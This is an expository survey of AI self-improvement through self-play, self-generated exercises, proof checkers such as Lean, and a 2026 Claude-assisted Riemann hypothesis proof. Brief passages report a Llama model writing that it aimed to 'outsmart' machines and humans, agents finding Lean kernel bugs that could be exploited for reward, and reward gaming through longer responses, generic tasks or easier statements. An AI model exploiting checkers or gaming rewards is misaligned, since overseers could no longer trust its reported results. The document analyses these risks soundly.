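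The distinction between information and computation explains why Schaul's closed system can achieve more than a closed training loop. His example is a sealed box containing an agent, a list of theorems and conjectures, and a checker for proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The agent earns a point for each new proof of a listed statement that passes the check. It can also add its own lemmas, which are smaller results that help with later proofs. An outside observer is waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

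The data-processing inequality applies to this box when the checker is counted as part of its state, so the box can never learn a password that nobody put into it. But the axioms inside already determine which statements have proofs, so the inequality does not prevent the box from finding a proof.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. The proof shows how much computation can uncover from axioms that people already had, although the system was not closed, since a mathematician took part and Claude had learned from human writing.

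*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses "closed-loop" more loosely, for a training process that runs without continuous human supervision, even if it uses outside verifiers or teacher models. The inequality sets no general limit on such loops.

### Whether self-training has to stall

Li and colleagues argue that in a loop without an outside signal, sampling errors and limited capacity make a model lose information in each round. They predict that its performance will therefore degrade and the model will collapse. The inequality does not support this step from information to performance. It allows a model to keep all its information and learn to use it better, as the player of the counter game does. In a self-training run by Wang and colleagues, accuracy rose for four rounds before it declined.

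Li and colleagues also report training a model to judge whether responses met certain standards, which it had to infer itself. They then repeatedly retrained it on its own judgements. It accepted fewer responses each time and eventually rejected almost everything, although the responses stayed the same. This is good evidence that a judge can drift without an outside reference. But the theorem doesn't predict that the judge would become stricter, and it would also hold for a judge that never changed.

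Zenil and colleagues argue that some loops stall because a new model trained only to imitate samples from the old model's distribution Q has the smallest expected loss when its own distribution is exactly Q. Perfect training therefore produces a copy of the old model. With a limited number of samples, the copy is imperfect and rare outputs disappear. If each generation adopts the frequencies in N samples from the last one, the chance that two random outputs differ falls, on average, to 1 − 1/N of its previous value each round. With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the original diversity remains after 100 rounds.

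This result applies to pure imitation. Many self-training loops also select among their outputs or spend extra computation on them, and either can steer what the model learns. The small network that taught itself to add longer and longer numbers is an example, though its researchers controlled how quickly the numbers got longer.

A little outside data can also be enough to prevent stagnation, even if its share shrinks toward zero, as long as it does not shrink too fast. Zenil and colleagues analyse a simple model in which each update mixes the current distribution with the true one. If the true distribution's share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error falls to 1% of its initial size after 99 rounds and continues toward zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial size.

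Others expect much more from computation. Schaul thinks only resources limit a closed system that meets his conditions on feedback and coverage. He imagines Socrates and a growing circle of philosophers debating undisturbed for thousands of years, and asks what knowledge they might have produced by now. They could have developed much of mathematics, but could not have deduced the number of moons around Jupiter. Despite their paper's sceptical title, Zenil and colleagues accept that self-play and automated proof can improve a system that generates nearly all its own data. They consider open-ended science harder, since a system has to invent its own tests as well as its theories.

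In their survey of recursive self-improvement, Chen and colleagues note that none of the impossibility results limits what bounded self-improvement can achieve when people direct it. People can supply facts and judgement, so this process is not a closed training loop.

Sutton and Javed doubt that simulators can be enough, and according to Sequoia Capital they call synthetic data "a big mistake". The inequality supports them on facts that a learner cannot deduce, such as the password or the number of Jupiter's moons, but not on chess, where the rules are complete.

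Many facts lie between these extremes, where a learner could deduce them in principle but not in practice. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a short program might reproduce much natural data by simulating the laws of physics, but that no real machine could come close to running it. The effect of a new drug on the liver may be such a fact. Even if known physics determines the effect, a laboratory can measure it long before a computer could calculate it from the motion of every atom. This is a practical reason to agree with Sutton about much of science, and it holds even if a learner already has all the information it needs.

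## Absolute Zero and R-Zero: language models that write their own exercises

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on exercises about short computer programs that the models wrote themselves. An interpreter, the software that runs programs, supplied the correct answers by running them. A few months later, *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the interpreter with a vote among the model's own answers, as the arithmetic program of Chen and colleagues did. Both methods raised scores on held-out tests, but R-Zero's scores began to fall after a few rounds.

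### One program, three exercises

Every exercise in Absolute Zero involves a program, an input and the program's output for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest. For example, a program might double every number in a list three times, add up the list after each doubling, and return the total of the three sums. For the list [1, 2], the sums are 6, 12 and 24, so the output is 42.

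| Exercise | What the solver sees | What it has to supply | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [1, 2] | The output | 42 |
| Abduction | The program and 42 | An input | [1, 2], [3] or any other list that adds up to 3 |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program | Any program that also gets the hidden examples right, such as "14 times the sum" |

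To propose a deduction or abduction exercise, the model writes a program and an input, and the interpreter computes the output. The proposer therefore can't make a false answer count as correct, whereas PowerPlay could with "2, 2 → 5". The interpreter also rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

The solver attempts each exercise several times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

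1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the solver has eight tries at finding an input that gives 42. The proposer earns 0.75 if two tries succeed, 0.875 if only one does, and nothing if all eight succeed or all eight fail. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. One model plays both roles and learns from both rewards.

### Gains on tests that people wrote

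Zhao and colleagues gave each model a single exercise to start from, a program that returns its input unchanged. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code. The researchers then tested the models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks that they had not used in training. The table gives average scores for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, and for Llama 3.1, a general model.

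| Model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

The gains in mathematics are more surprising, because all the practice was in code. Zhao and colleagues compare them with those of six models that other groups had trained on curated coding problems, whose mathematics scores rose by an average of 0.65 points. This comparison overstates Absolute Zero's advantage, because four of the six started from a version that already scored 37.0 in mathematics. The advantage is still large over the other two, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter coder model as Absolute Zero and gained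 3.6 and 4.6 points, while Absolute Zero gained 15.2.

That coder model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems, but lower in mathematics. Some of the tests are small. The AIME competition has 30 problems a year, so a rise from 6.7% to 20% on the 2024 paper means four more correct answers.

Training the proposer contributed little to these results. The general 7-billion-parameter model rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method and to 45.4 when the researchers trained only the solver role. Chen and colleagues found an equally small difference in arithmetic. However, the proposer changes during the run even when only the solver role is trained, because both roles use the same model. Reducing the variety of exercises lowered the score more, to 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw earlier exercises that it had to differ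 from, and to 43.3 when deduction was the only type of exercise.

The interpreter checks the model's answers but not how it reached them. While working on an exercise, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Nothing in the reward discourages such statements, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that these systems still need human oversight.

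### A vote in place of the interpreter

R-Zero starts with two copies of a model, one as proposer and one as solver, and has them work on mathematics questions. The solver answers each new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the *label*, the answer that counts as correct. If q is the share of the ten answers that match the label, the proposer earns

1 − 2|q − 1/2|

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. With six matching answers, it earns 0.8. If the question belongs to a group of near-duplicates that makes up a tenth of the batch, it earns 0.7.

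The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers matched. Absolute Zero's reward would work badly in this system because it is highest for exercises that the solver almost always fails, and when few of the ten answers agree, the most common one is unreliable.

Huang and colleagues followed models of three sizes through four rounds. The table shows their average scores on mathematics benchmarks.

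| Parameters | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

Larger models peaked later, but all three declined. Huang and colleagues call this a collapse, although the models still scored well above where they started. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.99 after training on human-labelled mathematics problems, about the same as R-Zero's best result, and 51.34 when it trained with R-Zero first and then on the labelled problems.

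Training the proposer helped more in R-Zero than in Absolute Zero. With an untrained proposer, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 4.9 points lower and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.6 points lower. In the same comparison, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero in mathematics by 3.5 points with the smaller model and 1.0 with the larger. This is weak evidence that checking answers by voting works better than checking them with an interpreter, because R-Zero had practised mathematics while Absolute Zero had practised code.

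To find out what was going wrong, the researchers took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated the answers of a stronger model, GPT-4o, as correct. The questions got harder, with the first round's solver getting 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third's. The accuracy of the labels also fell, from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

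### How the vote goes wrong

Many of R-Zero's later questions had no correct answer. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used a much newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to judge the questions and reports that the share of invalid ones grew over five rounds. In the fifth round, only 27.64% of the questions that passed R-Zero's filter were valid.

*Questioning the Questions* finds that the filter raised the share of invalid questions. Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove bad questions, since scattered answers often mean that a question is ambiguous. But it also removes questions on which the solver mostly agrees, which are probably the clearest. The filter may still have helped early on, because the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.07 after three rounds with it and 47.35 without it.

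A more direct test used two training sets of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. One also had 507 invalid questions, and the other had repaired versions of them with roughly the same difficulty. *Questioning the Questions* concludes from this comparison that invalid questions contribute to the solver's decline.

Repetition is another likely cause. R-Zero's penalty compares the wording of questions, so two versions of the same mathematical problem can count as different. It also compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can return to the same types of question in later rounds, as *R-Diverse* describes.

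*Tempo-Zero* (2026) measures the errors of voting more precisely, using video questions whose answers a program can compute. A majority vote would have picked the wrong label in 52.5% of 7,420 groups of eight answers. In 26.3% of the groups, the right answer appeared but lost the vote. In 14.8%, all eight answers were the same wrong option, so requiring unanimity would not have caught the error.

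The fall in label accuracy also occurs outside mathematics. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, whose label accuracy dropped from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

A model's labels can be much more accurate if it builds them from the solutions to smaller problems that it can already solve. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), one exercise was to find routes through a grid that grew larger each round. The labels that the model produced in one go were all wrong, while those it assembled from smaller routes were 99.1% correct in the first round and 93.8% correct in the twelfth. On exercises in Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer, the accuracy of the assembled labels fell from 90.6% to 80.6% in three rounds, so this method slows the build-up of errors but doesn't stop it.

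### Exercises that stop teaching

An interpreter prevents wrong labels, but it doesn't filter out useless exercises. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Absolute Zero's proposer tends to drift toward trivial programs that return their input unchanged. The proposer's reward should discourage this, since it is zero for any exercise that the solver always gets right. But Absolute Zero stores every valid exercise, whatever its reward, and shows the proposer samples from the store as examples, so trivial exercises may spread.

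Liu and colleagues reran Absolute Zero's published code for nine rounds with a 3-billion-parameter model. After each round, they estimated the new exercises' epiplexity, which is the amount of learnable structure they contained. On abduction exercises, the solver's average reward rose from 0.147 to 0.941, while the proposer's fell from −0.152 to −0.458. The exercises contained about 49,000 bits of learnable structure in the first round and about 180,000 in rounds six to eight, but only 49,000 again in the ninth, even though the solver's reward was much higher than at the start.

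These estimates need some caution because, for all three types of exercise, they jump between a low level and a high one with little in between. Each estimate comes from whichever pass through the training data gives the shortest total description, so switching passes could cause a jump even if the exercises had barely changed. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure is new and that learnable structure is not always useful for a given test.

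They propose three remedies, which they have not yet tested in a complete system:

- **Uneven roles.** Writing and checking an exercise is often easier than solving it, so a weaker proposer and verifier can train a stronger solver. The system then has to pass the solver's improvements back to them, or the exercises become too easy.
- **Growing capacity.** The model should gain parameters or reason for longer as the exercises get richer. R-Zero's results give this partial support, since larger models improved for longer before they declined.
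- **Outside information.** The proposer should look for new documents or other material on whatever the solver currently gets wrong.

### Marking schemes written from documents

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tests the use of outside information on tasks that have no single right answer, such as research reports and plans. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. A judge, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the same article and lists criteria for a good response. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the information it needs. The solver's main reward is the share of criteria its response meets, and the proposer's reward is highest when that share averages one half.

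The control trained the same models on about 9,000 curated prompts, with criteria that stronger models had written. The table shows average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks.

| Model | Before | SCOPE, round 1 | SCOPE, round 3 | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |

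SCOPE roughly matched training on curated prompts. For two of the three models, more than half of the gain came in the first round, when the models were also learning the format for searching in several steps, so the later gains are better evidence of improved skill. A language model graded these benchmarks, and such graders can share the judge's biases. But SCOPE also gained 7.8 to 13.8 points on short factual answers, where bias has less effect on grading.

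A language model judge is easier to fool than an interpreter. With Qwen3-8B, when Kwan and colleagues removed a check that each task was relevant to its article, the proposer drifted toward generic tasks, and the score after three rounds was 37.4, slightly below where the model had started. When they removed a penalty on long responses, the solver's responses kept getting longer because the judge preferred long ones, and the score fell to 32.8. The quality of the criteria mattered more than that of the grading. A smaller model could apply the criteria almost as well, but when it wrote them, it often left out specific facts from the article, and the solver's score dropped by 2.8 points.

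Other systems rely even less on fixed feedback. *J-Zero* (2026) lets the judge change along with the proposer and solver, and *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing without any starting data. A judge that changes during training could drift, as Li and colleagues' self-trained judge did.

### When harder exercises have to follow easier ones

Kwan and colleagues also tested whether the proposer has to keep learning as the solver improves. When they froze the proposer after the first round, Qwen3-8B gained only 0.8 points in the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 when the proposer kept learning. By the end, the solver met 71% of the criteria on the frozen proposer's tasks, which had become too easy for it.

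The way these systems learn explains why difficulty matters. R-Zero and SCOPE compare several attempts at the same exercise and reinforce the better ones, so they learn nothing from an exercise on which every attempt earns the same reward. If each of n attempts simply succeeds or fails, with a probability of success p, the chance of getting at least one of each is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this is 99% when p is one half and 57% when p is 10%, but only 0.8% when p is one in a thousand. A fixed mixture of exercises therefore works well if enough of them fall in the middle range. Working up from easy exercises helps when the solver almost never succeeds at the target and the easier exercises teach skills needed for it. This fits the results of Matiisen and colleagues, whose curriculum mattered far more in Minecraft than in addition.

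### Whether self-play adds abilities or sharpens old ones

A common objection to these results is that the training teaches the models nothing new. A language model picks its answers partly at random, so if it solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises the 5% to 60%, the model's exam score rises sharply, although it could already solve these problems. On this view, self-play only *sharpens* the model, making its occasional correct answers more frequent.

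One can test this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem and seeing whether it catches up. Absolute Zero's benchmark results don't show whether it would, because Zhao and colleagues took one answer per problem from each model.

The other results fit the objection fairly well. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter coder models started with almost the same overall score, about 40, but the larger one gained three points more. It had probably learned more before self-play than its starting score showed. The general 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.8 after self-play, while its developers' standard instruction-tuned version scored 46.7. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning to use existing knowledge on test questions.

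Voting is close to sharpening because it rewards the answer the model already gives most often. In R-Zero's first round, the untrained solver answered 48% of the sampled questions correctly, while its majority vote was right on 79%. Training on the votes raised the solver's accuracy to 59%. In the third round, the majority vote was right on 63% of questions, and the solver that produced the votes was right on 45%, so there was less to gain from imitating the vote. The small model that trained on its own signals also supports the objection, since it stalled on the larger puzzles about liars.

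But sharpening does not explain every case. AlphaZero began with random parameters, so it had no chess knowledge to sharpen. Lee and colleagues' network taught itself, using a simple filter, to add much longer numbers than those it started with. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, every route the model produced directly was wrong, so a vote could not have selected a correct one, but nearly all the routes it assembled from smaller pieces were correct. In each case, something besides the model's most frequent answer guided the training, whether the rules of a game, a filter or a way of combining solved problems.

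The line between the two is also less sharp than the objection suggests. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,250 attempts. If practice makes each step 95% reliable, it succeeds more than a third of the time. The original model could already do each step most of the time, but nobody who used it would have said it could solve the problem. If the model can then use those solutions as steps in longer problems, repeated sharpening can take it far beyond what it could do at the start, provided that something reliable checks the steps.

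## AlphaProof: a proof checker as the source of feedback

A *proof checker* is a program that reads a mathematical proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if each line follows logically from axioms, definitions and results already proved. Absolute Zero's interpreter shows what a program does with one input, but a proof checker can confirm a statement about infinitely many numbers. It also works on new statements, so a learner can invent its own theorems and still get correct feedback on its proofs.

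The checker most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura developed at Microsoft in 2013. Its users share a library called Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Until recently, people had to translate proofs by hand into a language the checker could read. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

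### What a proof checker can and cannot settle

A learner can write 2 + 2 = 5 in Lean, as PowerPlay could in its own tasks, but no valid proof exists. The learner can instead prove that 2 + 2 does not equal 5, so it can also find out that a statement is false. If it finds neither a proof nor a disproof, it learns nothing about whether the statement is true.

These verdicts are reliable only if the checking software is correct. Lean passes every proof through a small trusted program called the kernel. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in the kernel and in other checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. This would be a serious problem in training, because rewarding accepted proofs would also reinforce the exploit. Breitner has seen no agent try it without being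 explicitly asked. The usual precaution is to run several independent checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner has also written a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

Even a perfect checker cannot tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The blog post Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

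for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed and would accept a one-line disproof, which would have no bearing on the real theorem.

A Lean expert would notice this mistake quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind the statement take up around 5,600 lines. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully, and calls the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. This makes sense, because a mistake in one of the definitions would probably leave the list incomplete and the theorem false.

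A formal proof sometimes covers less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. But if a learner's reward depended only on whether its code passed the checker, the learner could earn the reward by proving an easier statement.

Lean checks only whether a proof is correct. It would accept a valid proof of 17 + 0 = 17 just as it would accept one of Fermat's Last Theorem, so AlphaProof needs another way to choose which statements are worth proving.

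### How AlphaProof learned from proofs and disproofs

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, mostly left that decision to people. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the system combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. An unfinished proof replaces the game position, the next proof step replaces the move, and the proof checker Lean replaces the rules that determine who has won.

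Board games supply endless positions, but people have written few mathematics problems in Lean. The developers therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language. This eventually produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the press release for the *Nature* paper on AlphaProof. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement. It then trained on every proof or disproof that Lean accepted, which helped it with harder problems.

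Searching for disproofs lets AlphaProof learn even from bad translations. If the translator produces the flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem, AlphaProof can disprove it, and the disproof is still correct mathematics. But if most bad translations are false for trivial reasons, such as overlooking the case of zero, the system will mainly learn to look for those mistakes.

### Practising on variants of one problem

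AlphaProof also kept training while it worked on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. It generated variations of each problem and trained on the proofs it found for them until it could prove the original. A variation might cover only even numbers, only rational numbers or only numbers below some limit, according to a post by Rute (2024) on the Lean community's chat forum about an interview with Google DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli.

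One of the contest's algebra problems shows why this could help. It asks for every real number α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. Suppose a learner first considers only whole values of α. Rounding then has no effect, and the sum is

α(1 + 2 + … + n) = α · n(n + 1)/2

Dividing by n gives α(n + 1)/2, which is a whole number for every n exactly when α is even.

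This easy case contains much of the solution. Adding an even number to any real α adds a multiple of n to the sum, so we only need to check α from −1 to 1. If α is between 0 and 1, the condition fails at the first n for which nα reaches 1. Every earlier term rounds down to 0 and the last one to 1, so the sum is 1, which is not a multiple of n because n is at least 2. A similar argument rules out values between −1 and 0, and the easy case already excludes −1 and 1. The answer is therefore the even whole numbers.

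Training on variants can save many attempts when a proof needs several unlikely ideas. Suppose it needs two, and a learner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding each in any attempt. Finding both in the same attempt takes 100 million attempts on average. If a variant needs only the first idea, the learner solves it after about 10,000 attempts. If training on that solution makes the idea come up half the time, the original problem takes about 20,000 more. However, the variant has to share an idea with the original, and the checker can't be used to determine in advance whether it does.

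In this phase AlphaProof changed its own practice distribution, concentrating it on variants of a single contest problem. The evaluation stayed the same, because proving a variant earned no points in the contest. The choice of what to practise depended on the contest problem but not on its solution.

### The 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, two in algebra and one in number theory. These included the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. For the algebra problem above, it had to find the answer as well as prove it. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

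Unlike the students, AlphaProof did not have to work out what the questions meant, because people translated them into Lean by hand. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems took up to three days on some problems. The result doesn't separate the effect of practising on variants from the effect of searching for so long.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who helped score the proofs, was impressed that a program could find a non-obvious construction. The newsletter Lemmata suspected that such systems could only grind out fairly straightforward solutions, since the two problems they failed to solve, both in combinatorics, seemed to need more creativity. That suspicion is hard to maintain given AI's later results in research mathematics. Lemmata did expect the formal verifier to make AlphaProof easier to scale up.

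### Learners that invent the statements

AlphaProof's variants started from a problem someone else had posed. A learner that has to invent every statement can easily produce useless ones. It can write 17 + 0 = 17, then 18 + 0 = 18, and so on, or give a theorem contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows.

The usual remedy is to reward conjectures that the solver can prove only with difficulty. Poesia and colleagues' Minimo (2024) starts with only the axioms of a subject such as arithmetic. One model writes and proves the conjectures, and it is trained to write ones that are provable but hard for it. Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (2025) starts with a language model already trained on some mathematics, gives it existing theorems to build on, and trains it on conjectures that its current solver can barely prove. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, the exercises are software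 specifications, and the verifier accepts only code that provably meets them.

Difficulty alone is a poor guide to a statement's value. A proposer could join ten unrelated easy theorems with the word "and". If the solver proves each one 90% of the time, it proves all ten only 35% of the time, so the combined statement looks fairly hard although it contains no new idea. The proof checker will not reject it, since the statement is true. A designer can ban long statements or use another model to judge which ones are relevant, but that model may have the same weaknesses as other learned judges.

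### Schaul's closed system and the Riemann hypothesis

In Schaul's sealed box, only new proofs of the listed statements earn points, so the agent gains nothing by accumulating lemmas like 17 + 0 = 17, but it does gain from a lemma that helps prove several listed theorems. Schaul expects the agent to learn to break theorems into parts and to write more and more reusable lemmas, until these lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

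The reward has two weaknesses. If a slightly altered proof of an old theorem counts as new, the agent can earn reward indefinitely from one easy theorem. The agent also earns nothing for partial progress toward a proof, so the list needs enough theorems of intermediate difficulty to lead it toward the hypothesis. Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem, so the example does not fully represent learning through language in general.

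His outside observer only has to determine whether the agent has proved the hypothesis. People actually had to do this when Levent Alpöge released his proof with Claude on November 20, 2026. The proof consisted of 175,187 files, far too many for anyone to read.

Volunteers first had to make sure that the proof established the right statement. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. The volunteers put this version in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. The checkers read an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

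Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the simple cheat of adding a proof's conclusion as an axiom. One independent checker accepted the whole exported proof in less than 28 minutes.

This part of Schaul's example has come true, since a proof checker can settle whether someone has proved the hypothesis, once people agree on the statement. The way Alpöge and Claude found the proof was less like his example:

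| | Schaul's closed system | The 2026 proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal | The people who wrote the list of statements | Alpöge |
| Knowledge at the start | The list and whatever the agent knows | Claude's training on human writing, Mathlib and published number theory |
| Help from outside during the work | None | Alpöge's ideas and guidance |
| What the system generated | Lemmas and proofs | Much of the argument and the formal proof |
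| Role of the checker | Provides the reward throughout | Confirmed the finished proof |

Alpöge supplied the goal and the opening strategy. He had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis, and he saw that an older argument for a related problem might carry over if one of its ingredients could be replaced. He steered the work toward a setting where this seemed possible. Claude then did much of the hardest mathematics, some of it in areas Alpöge did not know well, and contributed a large part of what was new.

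Yang and colleagues require self-improvement to run without continuous supervision and to feed its results into later rounds of learning. Schaul's box would qualify under these requirements. The collaboration between Alpöge and Claude would not, because Alpöge took part throughout and the aim was to prove one theorem, not to train a better model.

The proof also shows that proofs accepted by a checker can differ greatly in quality. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, compared with 17 million in the original. It proves the same theorems, and the checkers accept both. A reward of one point per proof would score them equally, although the shorter one is far more useful to anyone trying to understand the argument.

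Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that aims to explain the proof in the language of classical number theory. The November 22 draft still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright, although the Lean version is complete.

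An earlier attempt by Claude was a little closer to how Schaul's agent builds up its lemmas. Someone had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and it failed but found a new partial result, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product of the request. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, then worked out how it related to earlier research.

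## Pretraining on self-generated programs with no natural data

Most of the language models that trained on their own exercises had first been *pretrained* on an enormous amount of human writing, learning to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Cowsik and colleagues replaced the human writing with the output of short computer programs. One network, the generator, writes the programs, and another, the learner, is trained to predict what they print. Both start from random parameters. The researchers then tested the learner on text, images, music, speech and DNA, none of which either network had trained on.

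They also trained learners on programs drawn at random from the same programming language, with fixed probabilities. The experiment therefore compares a fixed training distribution with a changing one over the same space of tasks.

### One round of training

The programs run on a simple machine with a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. It has eight basic instructions: move left or right, add or subtract 1, start or end a loop, read a random number, and print. With enough time and memory, these can express any computation. Ten further instructions abbreviate common combinations, such as clearing a cell. For example, the program

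+[.++]

sets the first cell to 1, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Every string of instructions runs without an error, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets and stops any program that takes too long.

In each round, the generator writes about 1,000 programs. The system adds some programs from earlier rounds and slightly altered copies of successful ones. It chooses which programs to alter by sampling evenly across groups that differ in program length and depth of nested loops, so that rarer kinds are not lost. The machine runs all the programs, and the learner takes one training step on predicting each byte they print. The generator then trains to write more programs like those that earned high rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from the fixed distribution.

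The fixed distribution samples instructions at random until it reaches an end marker. All 19 symbols are equally likely, so each extra instruction makes a particular program 19 times less likely. This favours short programs, as Solomonoff induction does.

### Why a reward for difficulty selects noise

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output the learner predicted badly. Like Schmidhuber's early reward for prediction errors, this would have favoured noise. A loop of just two instructions can produce noise by reading random numbers and printing them.

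They chose a reward that depends on what the learner has recently managed to learn:

r = |Σ sᵢ gᵢ Δᵢ|

Here gᵢ is the change in parameter i that would help the learner predict the program's output, and Δᵢ is how far that parameter has moved since the midpoint of the training done so far. The factor sᵢ adjusts for the size of the training method's steps.

Suppose a learner has only two parameters. Since the halfway point, the first has risen by 0.4 and the second has not moved. If every sᵢ is 1, three programs might score as follows:

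| Program's output | Bits per byte | Helpful change, g | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same byte repeated | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Random bytes | 8 | (0, 1.5) | 0 |
| An unfamiliar counting sequence | 5 | (1, 0.5) | 0.4 |

Bits per byte measure the learner's prediction error, and guessing evenly among the 256 possible bytes gives a score of 8. The alignment reward is highest for the counting sequence, which the learner has not mastered but which builds on its recent progress, whereas a reward for difficulty would be highest for the random bytes.

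A version closer to compression progress measured how much the learner's loss on a program fell after one training step. It did much worse, partly because some of its runs failed.

### The fixed and changing distributions compared

Cowsik and colleagues tested variants of the method on learners with one million parameters. In one variant, they shuffled the rewards among the programs in each round, so that a program's reward was unrelated to its output. The table gives bits per byte (lower is better), and each figure combines the predictions of four learners.

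| Test data | Fixed distribution | Shuffled rewards | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Images | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Speech | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
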